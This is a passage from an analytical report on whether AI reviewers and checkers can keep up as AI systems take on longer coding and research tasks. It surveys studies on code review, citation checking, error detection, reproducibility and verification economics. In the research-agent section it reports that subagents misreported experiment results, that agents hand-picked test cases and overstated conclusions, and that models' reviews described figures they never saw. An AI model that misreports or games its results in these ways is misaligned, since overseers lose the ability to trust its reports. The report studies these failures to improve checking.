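An AI reviewer can instead score a change against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on changes to the Lean library mathlib. Every change already passed Lean's checks, so the reviewer only had to judge whether it belonged in the library. The Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, assessed each change on eight criteria, using the code, style guidance, linter results (warnings from automatic style checks) and the contributor's description.

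Codex approved nearly everything. Its average accuracy on the two groups in the table below was 52%, while approving every change would have scored 50%. Some of the changes it should have rejected may have needed only a small revision, which would make them hard to recognize. Mathlib shows that formal proof doesn't remove the need for human review. About 300 changes were waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks, and the project considers this queue the main limit on its growth.

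A rubric can also be revised using past decisions. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that rewrites an AI judge's instructions until its verdicts on earlier code changes match people's decisions to merge or abandon them. The system was used to recalibrate the judge for an agent that makes programs faster.

| Judge and changes | Merged changes approved | Other changes rejected |
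|---|---|---|
| Codex on mathlib | 92% of 500 | 12% of 500 |
| Meta, current changes, before recalibration | 6 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| Meta, current changes, after recalibration | 8 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| Meta, older changes, before recalibration | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Meta, older changes, after recalibration | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Meta's samples are tiny, but they suggest that feedback can make a judge noticeably better at recognizing good changes. The recalibrated judge did worse on changes from an older version of the agent's workflow, so a team would probably have to recalibrate it whenever the agent changes. Recalibrating takes little human work, because people decide what to merge anyway.

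Some decisions can't be predicted from the code. Shahidi and colleagues gave a second model each change with its outcome and had it set aside the changes whose outcomes it couldn't explain. It set aside 60% of the changes that people had abandoned after review. Reviewers had recorded a reason for 38 of these, and in 24 of the 38, the reason wasn't a visible problem in the code. For example, someone had already done the same work, or newer work had replaced the change.

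### Design decisions on longer tasks

A project's conventions need encoding only once, so that part of the human work doesn't grow with the length of a task. But longer tasks involve more design decisions and more unstated wishes. If repairs always took a third of the original working time, as in METR's four passing changes, a person would spend about 5 hours on repairs for a 16-hour task and 53 hours for a 160-hour one. Newer models' work probably needs less repair, but to keep the hours flat, that fraction would have to fall to a tenth as tasks became ten times as long.

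Maintainers' standards also reduce the length of tasks that a team can safely delegate. In the March study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying maintainers. METR is confident that the gap is large, but its data are too noisy to show whether the two horizons are growing at different rates.

METR suggests that standards for documentation and code quality may matter less once agents do most of the programming. But people still make most of the changes to agents' code, and the agents that Patel and colleagues tested also did worse when they had to build on it. Neither problem matters much for a script that someone will run once and delete, so checking its output may be enough.

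## Checking long documents, analyses and research

A checker can't test a market report or research paper by running it, as it can with code. Except for mathematics that a proof checker can confirm, it has to compare the text with itself or with something outside it, such as a cited source or a data file. It can check whether the sources exist, whether they support the claims, whether the numbers agree, whether rerunning the analysis gives the same result, and whether the conclusion is warranted. These checks get less reliable in roughly that order, and the client usually cares most about the conclusion.

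### Whether the cited sources exist

To check a reference, a program extracts its title, authors, year and identifier, looks them up in publication databases and reports any mismatch. Human reviewers often miss fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes 100 of them in 53 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarizes an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, which found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

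*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on a mix of real references and invented or altered ones. The last column of the table shows how many flags would be right if 2% of references were bad, a rate the researchers consider realistic for conference papers.

| Checker | Bad references detected | Real references wrongly flagged | Correct flags at 2% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 1 in 6 |
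| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 1 in 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 1 in 39 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 1 in 25 |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 1 in 3 |

Because bad references are rare, the false alarm rate largely determines how much work a checker creates for people. GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference when even one database lacked it, although no database is complete. The last checker avoids this by using a language model only for references that the rule-based program can't settle. The researchers developed that program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

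Tools already available to the public did worse on false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references from three documents. Each tool found 18 to 32 of the 33 bad references but wrongly flagged 20 to 53 of the 71 real ones.

Someone has to check these flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. If each check took five minutes, the work took about 39 hours, or 77 minutes for each confirmed case. As with code, longer work produces more false alarms. At Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate, 500 real references would produce about 77 false alarms.

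### Whether the sources support the claims

A document may cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives an example from an AI-written financial report, which stated that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024. The report cited the regulator's page, which gives the closing date as 3 November.

To catch such errors, a checker splits the document into claims, retrieves each cited source and asks a language model whether the source supports the claim. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs the model to label each claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or lacking enough material to decide. A claim counts as partly supported if the source backs only one part of it.

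*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A person who only checks whether the links look relevant would therefore miss most of the unsupported claims.

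These figures may be somewhat too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every preceding uncited sentence, which the writer may not have intended. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Research agents' citation accuracy was 78% to 94% on an earlier benchmark, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

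More research made the reports less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The earlier formula for the required detection rate assumes a constant number of faults per hour of work. If longer research produces more faults per claim, checkers have to improve even faster than that formula implies.

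Support checkers also make mistakes. *GANDR* (2026) compared a checker for AI-written legal answers with two law-trained people on 148 claims. The checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that the people questioned, and 80.2% of its flags were right. It would probably detect a smaller share in ordinary use. The sample contained equal numbers of claims for each of the checker's four verdicts, but in an ordinary document the checker would pass a larger share of the claims, including more of the faulty ones. It also can't judge claims that it left out when splitting up the text.

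Automatic grading systems often combine the verdicts into one score for the whole report. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives each claim 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, then takes the average. A report with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 0.8, even if the client will act on the unsupported claim.

A supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong or out of date. The checker may also use only part of the source. *ScientistOne* (2026), for example, compares claims about other papers only with those papers' abstracts, so it could miss a limitation that appears later in the text.

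### Whether the numbers and statements agree

Checking numbers is easy if the writer records where each one came from. In *ScientistOne*, an AI writer links each number to a line in the experiment log or another record, and a program checks that they match, treating 0.25 and 25% as the same value. Most documents have no such links, so a reviewer has to search the text for contradictions.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested this in August by inserting 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to an AI conference. For example, an abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times when the figure in the results section was 2.25. Alharbi verified that each error could be detected from the rest of the paper. Two models wrote 9,900 reviews, including 3,960 of the papers with errors.

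By default, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. A one-sentence instruction to verify the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%. Without the instruction, neither model noticed any of the reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Reviews could also look more thorough than they were, since half of those written without access to the figures described them anyway.

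The experiment used two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, so its detection rates are weak evidence about current models. Still, the added sentence takes almost no effort, and the experiment shows that a model asked for a review doesn't necessarily check the facts.

A checker designed to find mistakes did much better in *To Err Is Human* (2025). It reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of them (83%), or more than four per paper, and considered 86 of those substantive. But when the researchers inserted 90 mistakes, the checker found only 60% of them. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which human experts also missed major errors and recommended accepting flawed papers.

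Combining checkers can catch more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The study didn't measure false alarms, which would also add up across systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it.

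### Whether the analysis gives the same result again

To check an analysis, someone can run the original code on the original data and have a program compare the new results with the reported ones. With the same software and the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the results should match almost exactly. Getting the code, data and seed is often harder than running the check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that developers had released the code for 83% of 24 automated research systems but had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

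Agents can do much of the rerunning of analyses. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which agents reproduced published research far better than they could two years earlier. Once the code and data are ready to run, a longer analysis mostly takes more computing time, so this check comes closest to keeping human effort flat.

An analysis can give the same result every time it is rerun and still be wrong. Suppose a shop records a missing delivery time as 999 days, and its data contain nine deliveries of three days and one missing value. An analysis that includes the 999 gives an average of 102.6 days instead of three, and so does every rerun. Writing a new analysis from scratch could expose this mistake, but two analyses can also differ when neither contains a mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' 88 analyses of how long AI-written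 code survives, reasonable choices of method led to different findings.

### Whether the conclusion is warranted

A document can pass every check so far and still be badly wrong. Suppose an online shop asks an agent whether a longer refund period would increase its profits, and five equally large trials at similar shops have measured the effect.

| Trial | Change in profit | In the agent's report |
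|---|---|---|
| A | +3% | Yes |
| B | +2% | Yes |
| C | +1% | Yes |
| D | −5% | No |
| E | −6% | No |

The report cites trials A, B and C, gives their average as a gain of 2%, and recommends extending the refund period. All three sources exist and support the sentences that cite them, the arithmetic is right, and rerunning the analysis gives 2% again. But the report leaves out two other trials, and the average of all five is a loss of 1%.

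A checker that reads only the report and its sources can't find this mistake. It has to search for trials that the report doesn't mention, for example by having a second agent collect the evidence independently. If the second agent finds D and E, someone still has to decide whether they belong in the average. If both had been at furniture shops, where returns are unusually expensive, leaving them out might have been reasonable.

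Literature reviews depend heavily on this kind of judgment. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers to compare pairs of reviews on AI topics they knew, without knowing who or what had written each one. The recruits made about 3,000 comparisons on five criteria. When a human draft was compared with an AI draft and there was a clear winner, the human draft won 77% of the time.

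The language model Qwen3-235B then judged 500 of the pairs. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely the model's ranking of the human drafts and nine AI systems matched the experts' ranking (1 is a perfect match).

| Criterion | Rank correlation, AI judge and experts | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 0.55 | 83% |
| Support for claims | 0.44 | 56% |
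| Structure | 0.47 | 64% |
| Suggestions for research | 0.43 | 56% |
| Overall usefulness | 0.47 | 86% |

The judge agreed fairly well with experts on coverage and less well on support and synthesis. Its low score on support is only weak evidence against it, because the experts often disagreed with each other about support too. In *DEER* (2025), two people agreed closely on whether a given source supported a given claim, but comparing the support in two whole documents is much harder, partly because it requires deciding which claims matter most. The experts mostly agreed with each other on overall usefulness, so the judge's poor score there is a real weakness.

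The judge also strongly preferred machine-written text. It ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten for overall usefulness, while experts ranked them first. Most of the disagreement seems to come from this preference. In the published overall scores, the judge put the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. This comparison is approximate, because those scores imply a correlation of about 0.64 when the human drafts are included, higher than the reported 0.47. Such a judge might help a developer compare two AI systems, but not decide whether either can replace a human author.

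Showing the judge examples based on earlier expert comparisons raised its overall agreement with experts from 0.47 to 0.79. The examples of good research suggestions came only from human drafts, which may have biased the judge towards them. Experts would also have to supply new examples as a field changes.

### Agents that attempted original research

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model fees and additional computing power for experiments. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

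The agents did all the engineering. They fixed problems with their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

Automatic checks could have caught some of the faults, and the agents' own AI reviewers did catch others.

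| Fault | Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Papers ran onto a tenth page, over a nine-page limit | Count the pages | Both final papers broke the limit |
| One agent saved an access token in its code repository | Scan for passwords and tokens | The token went into the repository |
| Subagents misreported results five times | Compare reports with the experiment records | The main agent caught all five |
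| Hand-picked test cases made one result look better | AI review | The reviewer noticed, but the fault remained |
| A few failed attempts became a claim that no method could work | AI review | The reviewer noticed, but the fault remained |

The agents never recommended acceptance in their self-reviews during fifteen rounds of revision. But the reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again with a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

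These rejections don't show that the AI reviewers were accurate. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To tell the difference, Kirgis and colleagues would need to test the reviewers on some good papers too.

The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are also a very small sample. Human verdicts on research vary a lot too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reached different acceptance decisions on roughly a quarter of the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers, but each in-depth review takes an expert days.

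### Claims that depend on one another

If the claims in a document are independent, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of claims. In a long piece of research, later claims depend on earlier ones, and the text may pass through several agents before it reaches the client. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes research systems in which some agents write notes and another turns the notes into a report. Its human annotators check whether each sentence of the report matches the notes, without opening the original sources. A sentence can pass this test even if the note misrepresents its source, so a full check has to cover each stage.

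Corrections can make checking work grow faster than the document. Suppose 2% of a report's claims are wrong, these mistakes emerge only after a first check of the whole report, and each correction requires rechecking every claim that depends on the corrected one.

| Claims in the report | First checks | Rechecks if every later claim depends on each one | Rechecks if five later claims depend on each one |
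|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | About 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | About 10,000 | 100 |

In the third column, a mistake affects half of the report on average, so a report ten times as long needs about 55 times as many checks. If each claim affects only five others, the number of checks grows tenfold. Most documents probably fall between these cases, since a background section may affect very little while a central estimate affects nearly everything after it.

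Checking claims in order and correcting each one before moving on avoids most rechecking, but only for mistakes the checker finds when it first reaches them. People often discover missing evidence much later. If someone finds trials D and E after the agent has based a sales forecast, a stock plan and a budget on the 2% gain, all three need checking again.

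## Whether checking tools improve as fast as AI systems

Every detection rate describes a checker at one point in time. Next year's checkers will probably be better, but generators will also take on longer tasks, so the number of faults that checkers miss will depend on whether checkers or generators improve faster.

### How quickly tasks are lengthening

In January, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, the shortest doubling time among recent estimates. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in giving 3.6 months for the November update, and reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

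These estimates depend partly on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

Measuring time horizons above 16 hours is also a checking problem. METR needs tasks of that length, a reliable measure of how long each one takes a human, and a scoring method that a capable agent can't exploit. Kinniment and colleagues describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR also warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure some models late or skip them.

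Progress on ordinary work may be slower than the benchmarks suggest. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

AI development may be speeding up. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) describes a METR report based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that its index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

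### What this growth requires of checkers

In the earlier illustration, a one-hour task contained 0.5 faults on average, and checks had to catch 80% of them to keep escaped faults at 0.1 per task. If tasks double in length every four months, they are eight times as long after a year, and the required detection rate rises to 97.5%. The table shows how the required rate changes with the doubling time and with the generator's fault rate per hour of work.

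| Doubling time | Task length after a year | Fault rate unchanged | Fault rate halves | Fault rate falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 hours | 97.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 3.6 months | 10 hours | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.1% |
| 89 days | 17 hours | 98.8% | 97.7% | 95.3% |

Longer horizons are evidence that the fault rate is falling. If faults per hour fell as fast as horizons grew, 80% detection would still be enough for an eight-hour task.

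However, horizons reflect only the faults that METR's scoring detects. Suppose that it can detect half of the generator's faults, and that these become eight times rarer in a year while the other half, such as misread requirements and security flaws, stay as common as before. An eight-hour task then contains 0.25 faults that the scoring can detect and 2 that it can't. Even if checkers caught all of the first kind, they would also have to catch 95% of the second, compared with 60% a year earlier.

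Checking tools need to improve most at finding faults that nobody measures regularly, and may not need to improve much at finding the faults that benchmarks count.

### How quickly checkers are improving

No one seems to publish a regular measurement of checkers on a fixed set of faults, as METR does for generators on tasks. The nearest evidence comes from pairs of results. If a checker missed a share m₀ of faults at first and a share m₁ after T months, and the share fell at a steady rate, it halved every

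$$h = \frac{T\ln 2}{\ln(m_0/m_1)}$$

months. With an unchanged fault rate, the share of missed faults has to halve each time task length doubles, so h can be compared directly with the doubling times above.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Time between | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed by Claude Opus 4.6, then Claude Opus 5 (Yang and colleagues) | 52.3% | 28.1% | About 5 months | 5.6 months |
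| Planted flaws missed in the AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA) | 63% | 14% | About 12 months | 5.5 months |
| Dafny programs that models failed to prove correct (Bursuc and colleagues) | 32% | 4% | 12 months | 4 months |

Only the comparison by Yang and colleagues used the same known bugs for both checkers. It covers two models from one company and doesn't include false alarms. The cyber competition used different challenges in its two rounds, and writing a proof for a correct program is a different task from finding a fault.

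If these rates were typical, AI reviewers would be improving quickly but not quite fast enough. Task length would double every four months while the share of faults missed would halve every 5.6 months, so the number of missed faults per task would grow by about 80% a year. A fall of about 45% a year in the generator's fault rate would cancel this out. That seems achievable for ordinary bugs, though two results are far too few to support a forecast. The share of faults missed may also stop falling if reviewers have the same blind spots.

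Models can also find flaws that people have missed in existing code. Teams from DARPA's competition found 83 such vulnerabilities, but nobody knows how many they overlooked, so the detection rate is unknown. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, recent models still missed about three in ten of the flaws in their own code.

Better vulnerability finders also help attackers, who can run the same models on code that a company has already released. Released code may contain fewer flaws, but attackers may find a larger share of them, which would raise the expected loss from each one.

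Two tasks in METR's November update test models' checking skills on problems with no automatic answer. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither result has an earlier score for comparison, so they show a weakness in judgment but not whether it is shrinking.

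### Why checkers might keep up

AI systems that do the work and AI reviewers that check it run on the same models, so each new model can improve both. A company that switches to a better coding agent can start using the agent's underlying model, or a rival's, to review its work the same day.

In many fields, checking an answer is also easier than producing it. A proof checker can confirm a proof in seconds even if it took years to find. Even Catalini and colleagues, who are generally pessimistic about verification, accept that people can safely use AI to find proofs or predict protein structures, because the answer can be checked without understanding how the AI reached it.

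The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* argues that in programming, reliably verifying a sophisticated solution has become harder than producing one. According to the paper, a checker should be cheap enough to use at scale, reflect what the person wanted, and resist manipulation. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to manipulate but cover little of what the person wanted. AI judges are cheap and cover more but are easier to exploit. Expert review is too slow and expensive to use at scale.

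Low computing costs are another reason for optimism. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent repeatedly uses a product as a customer would, reports what breaks, fixes it and checks the fix. Over seven weeks, the system merged more than 1,094 pull requests in two products. Roy puts the cost at about $0.38 per merged pull request, on flat-rate subscriptions of about $350 a month. On such a plan, an extra check costs almost nothing until the user reaches the plan's limit.

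The system doesn't rely on tests written by the agent that wrote the code. In one case, 38 unit tests passed although the feature didn't work at all. A new agent with no information about the implementation therefore tries out the feature, and models from other companies review every pull request. For one product, a toolkit for blockchain trading strategies, the system can also run transactions on a copy of a blockchain and check whether the account balances change correctly.

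Roy reports no regressions (changes that broke something that used to work), but this result comes from the system's own checks, so it would not include any regressions they missed. The $0.38 also seems to leave out the time people spend deciding what the products should do. Trading software is a favourable case because an account balance is much easier to check than whether a refund policy is fair.

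Testing may take much longer as a product grows. Half of the system's scenarios combine two or more features, because many bugs appear only when features are combined. Roy reports that one full scenario in the trading toolkit takes 80 to 230 minutes. At that rate, testing all 4,950 pairs of 100 features one after another would take 275 to 790 days. The system could run scenarios in parallel or test only the most likely pairs, but testing fewer pairs would miss more bugs.

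### The case that verification will fall behind

Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating work will keep falling while the cost of verifying it is limited by human time. Their model gives each task two costs:

$$c_A = \frac{\mathcal{H}}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})} \qquad\qquad c_H = w\,\frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

The cost to automate a task, c_A, rises with the task's complexity (𝓗) and falls as computing power (K_C), public knowledge (A) and a company's private knowledge (K_IP) grow. The cost to verify the result, c_H, is an expert's wage (w) multiplied by the time until it is clear whether the result is right (t_fb), divided by the expert's experience (S). That time can range from milliseconds for an error caught by a compiler to years for an investment decision.

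Employers automate a task when the cost of doing it with AI (c_A) is below the wage, and they can afford to verify it when the cost of verification (c_H) is below their verification budget. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply enough to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. More computing power widens the gap by lowering c_A without affecting c_H.

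Reviewers' experience may also decline, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it. If AI takes over entry-level tasks, fewer people will become expert reviewers. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* mentions research, cited by the economists, in which employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by around 16%. That fits the argument, but it doesn't show that reviewers have become less skilled. In the model, experts' wages can also rise faster than experience speeds up their work, so expert checking could become more expensive even though it takes less time.

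The gap can understate the problem. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. If only 20% of tasks are in both groups, AI can cheaply do another 40% that people can't afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues calculate this overlap separately, which is more useful than the gap for deciding what to delegate.

### Whether human time really sets the limit

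The claim that human time limits verification is partly true by definition. In the model, a check counts as part of producing the work once it becomes measurable, for example when someone turns a requirement into a unit test. Verification includes only the checks that no tool can do, so better tools can reduce the amount of work the claim applies to but can never disprove it.

Whether verification cost stays flat depends on how much of that work each extra hour of a task creates. This may be almost none for a compiler and several minutes for an online shop.

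The formula for c_H also counts waiting as work. If it takes a year instead of a month to learn whether a result is correct, the cost of verification is twelve times as high, even if the expert spends the same hour checking it. Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that the expert remains responsible for the result the whole time. But the loss from an undetected fault depends on how likely the fault is and how much damage it does, and neither need be proportional to the expert's wage. Automatic checks can also shorten the wait, and better monitoring can lower c_H in the model.

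An extension of the model allows AI to do the verification. Its cost is then

$$c_H^{*} = \min\left(w\,\frac{t_{fb}}{S},\ \frac{\xi}{K_C}\right)$$

where ξ is a constant. AI verification therefore gets cheaper in proportion to computing power, just as automation does, and human time no longer sets a minimum cost.

The case against AI verification then depends on its quality. Catalini and colleagues argue that checkers share the generator's blind spots, so verification appears to keep up while undetected errors accumulate. They represent this with a multiplier, which they assume is much larger than 1 but don't estimate.

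Studies of correlated errors give a rough idea of how much shared blind spots matter. At the correlation of 0.39 measured in the panel of nine AI judges, two checkers that each miss 20% of faults would let about 10% past both of them, 2.6 times as many as independent checkers would. Adding the second checker still halves the number of missed faults. Shared blind spots therefore limit AI checkers but don't make them useless, although errors could be more correlated between a generator and its checker than between two judges.

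### More code but few extra releases

Field studies show what happens when companies produce more code than people can easily check. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three types of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier.

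| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The two figures in the most quoted comparison, a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is still far more than the rise in releases.

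Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work in the later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-assisted output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, final output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

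where X is the amount of code and H is the amount that people can handle in the later stages, both starting at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H doesn't change, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by just 26%. If better tools also doubled H, output would be about 2.3 times its original level.

This suggests relieving people of later work could be very valuable, but it doesn't show how much of that work is checking. Deciding what to release, finding customers and polishing a product also take time. The study also doesn't measure faults directly. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose while total use of new apps didn't, which could mean the extra apps were bad or people hadn't discovered them yet.

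### Companies that review less

Reviewers have become less thorough by at least one measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with AI use. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests with no detectable AI use. Some of the decline may be harmless, since AI reviewers can make routine comments that people used to write.

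In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per developer had reached 2.09 times their earlier level. The researchers' main estimate of the increase linked to each developer's own use of AI is smaller, at 1.46 times.

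Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company coped mostly by adding AI review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
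| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by only about two-thirds in total, and by about a tenth per reviewer. By that measure, human checking per reviewer stayed nearly flat while the company's output tripled. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without written human comments.

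The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the standard for merging may have changed, and developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that reversing it is the best response. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects, production incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

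The changes were also short. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which would be well under an hour of skilled work at the 100 lines an hour used in earlier examples. Good results at that size don't show that the same mix of AI review and silent approval would work for a 16-hour task. To find out whether checking kept up even for the short changes, someone would have to count the faults in random samples of merged code from before and after the target.
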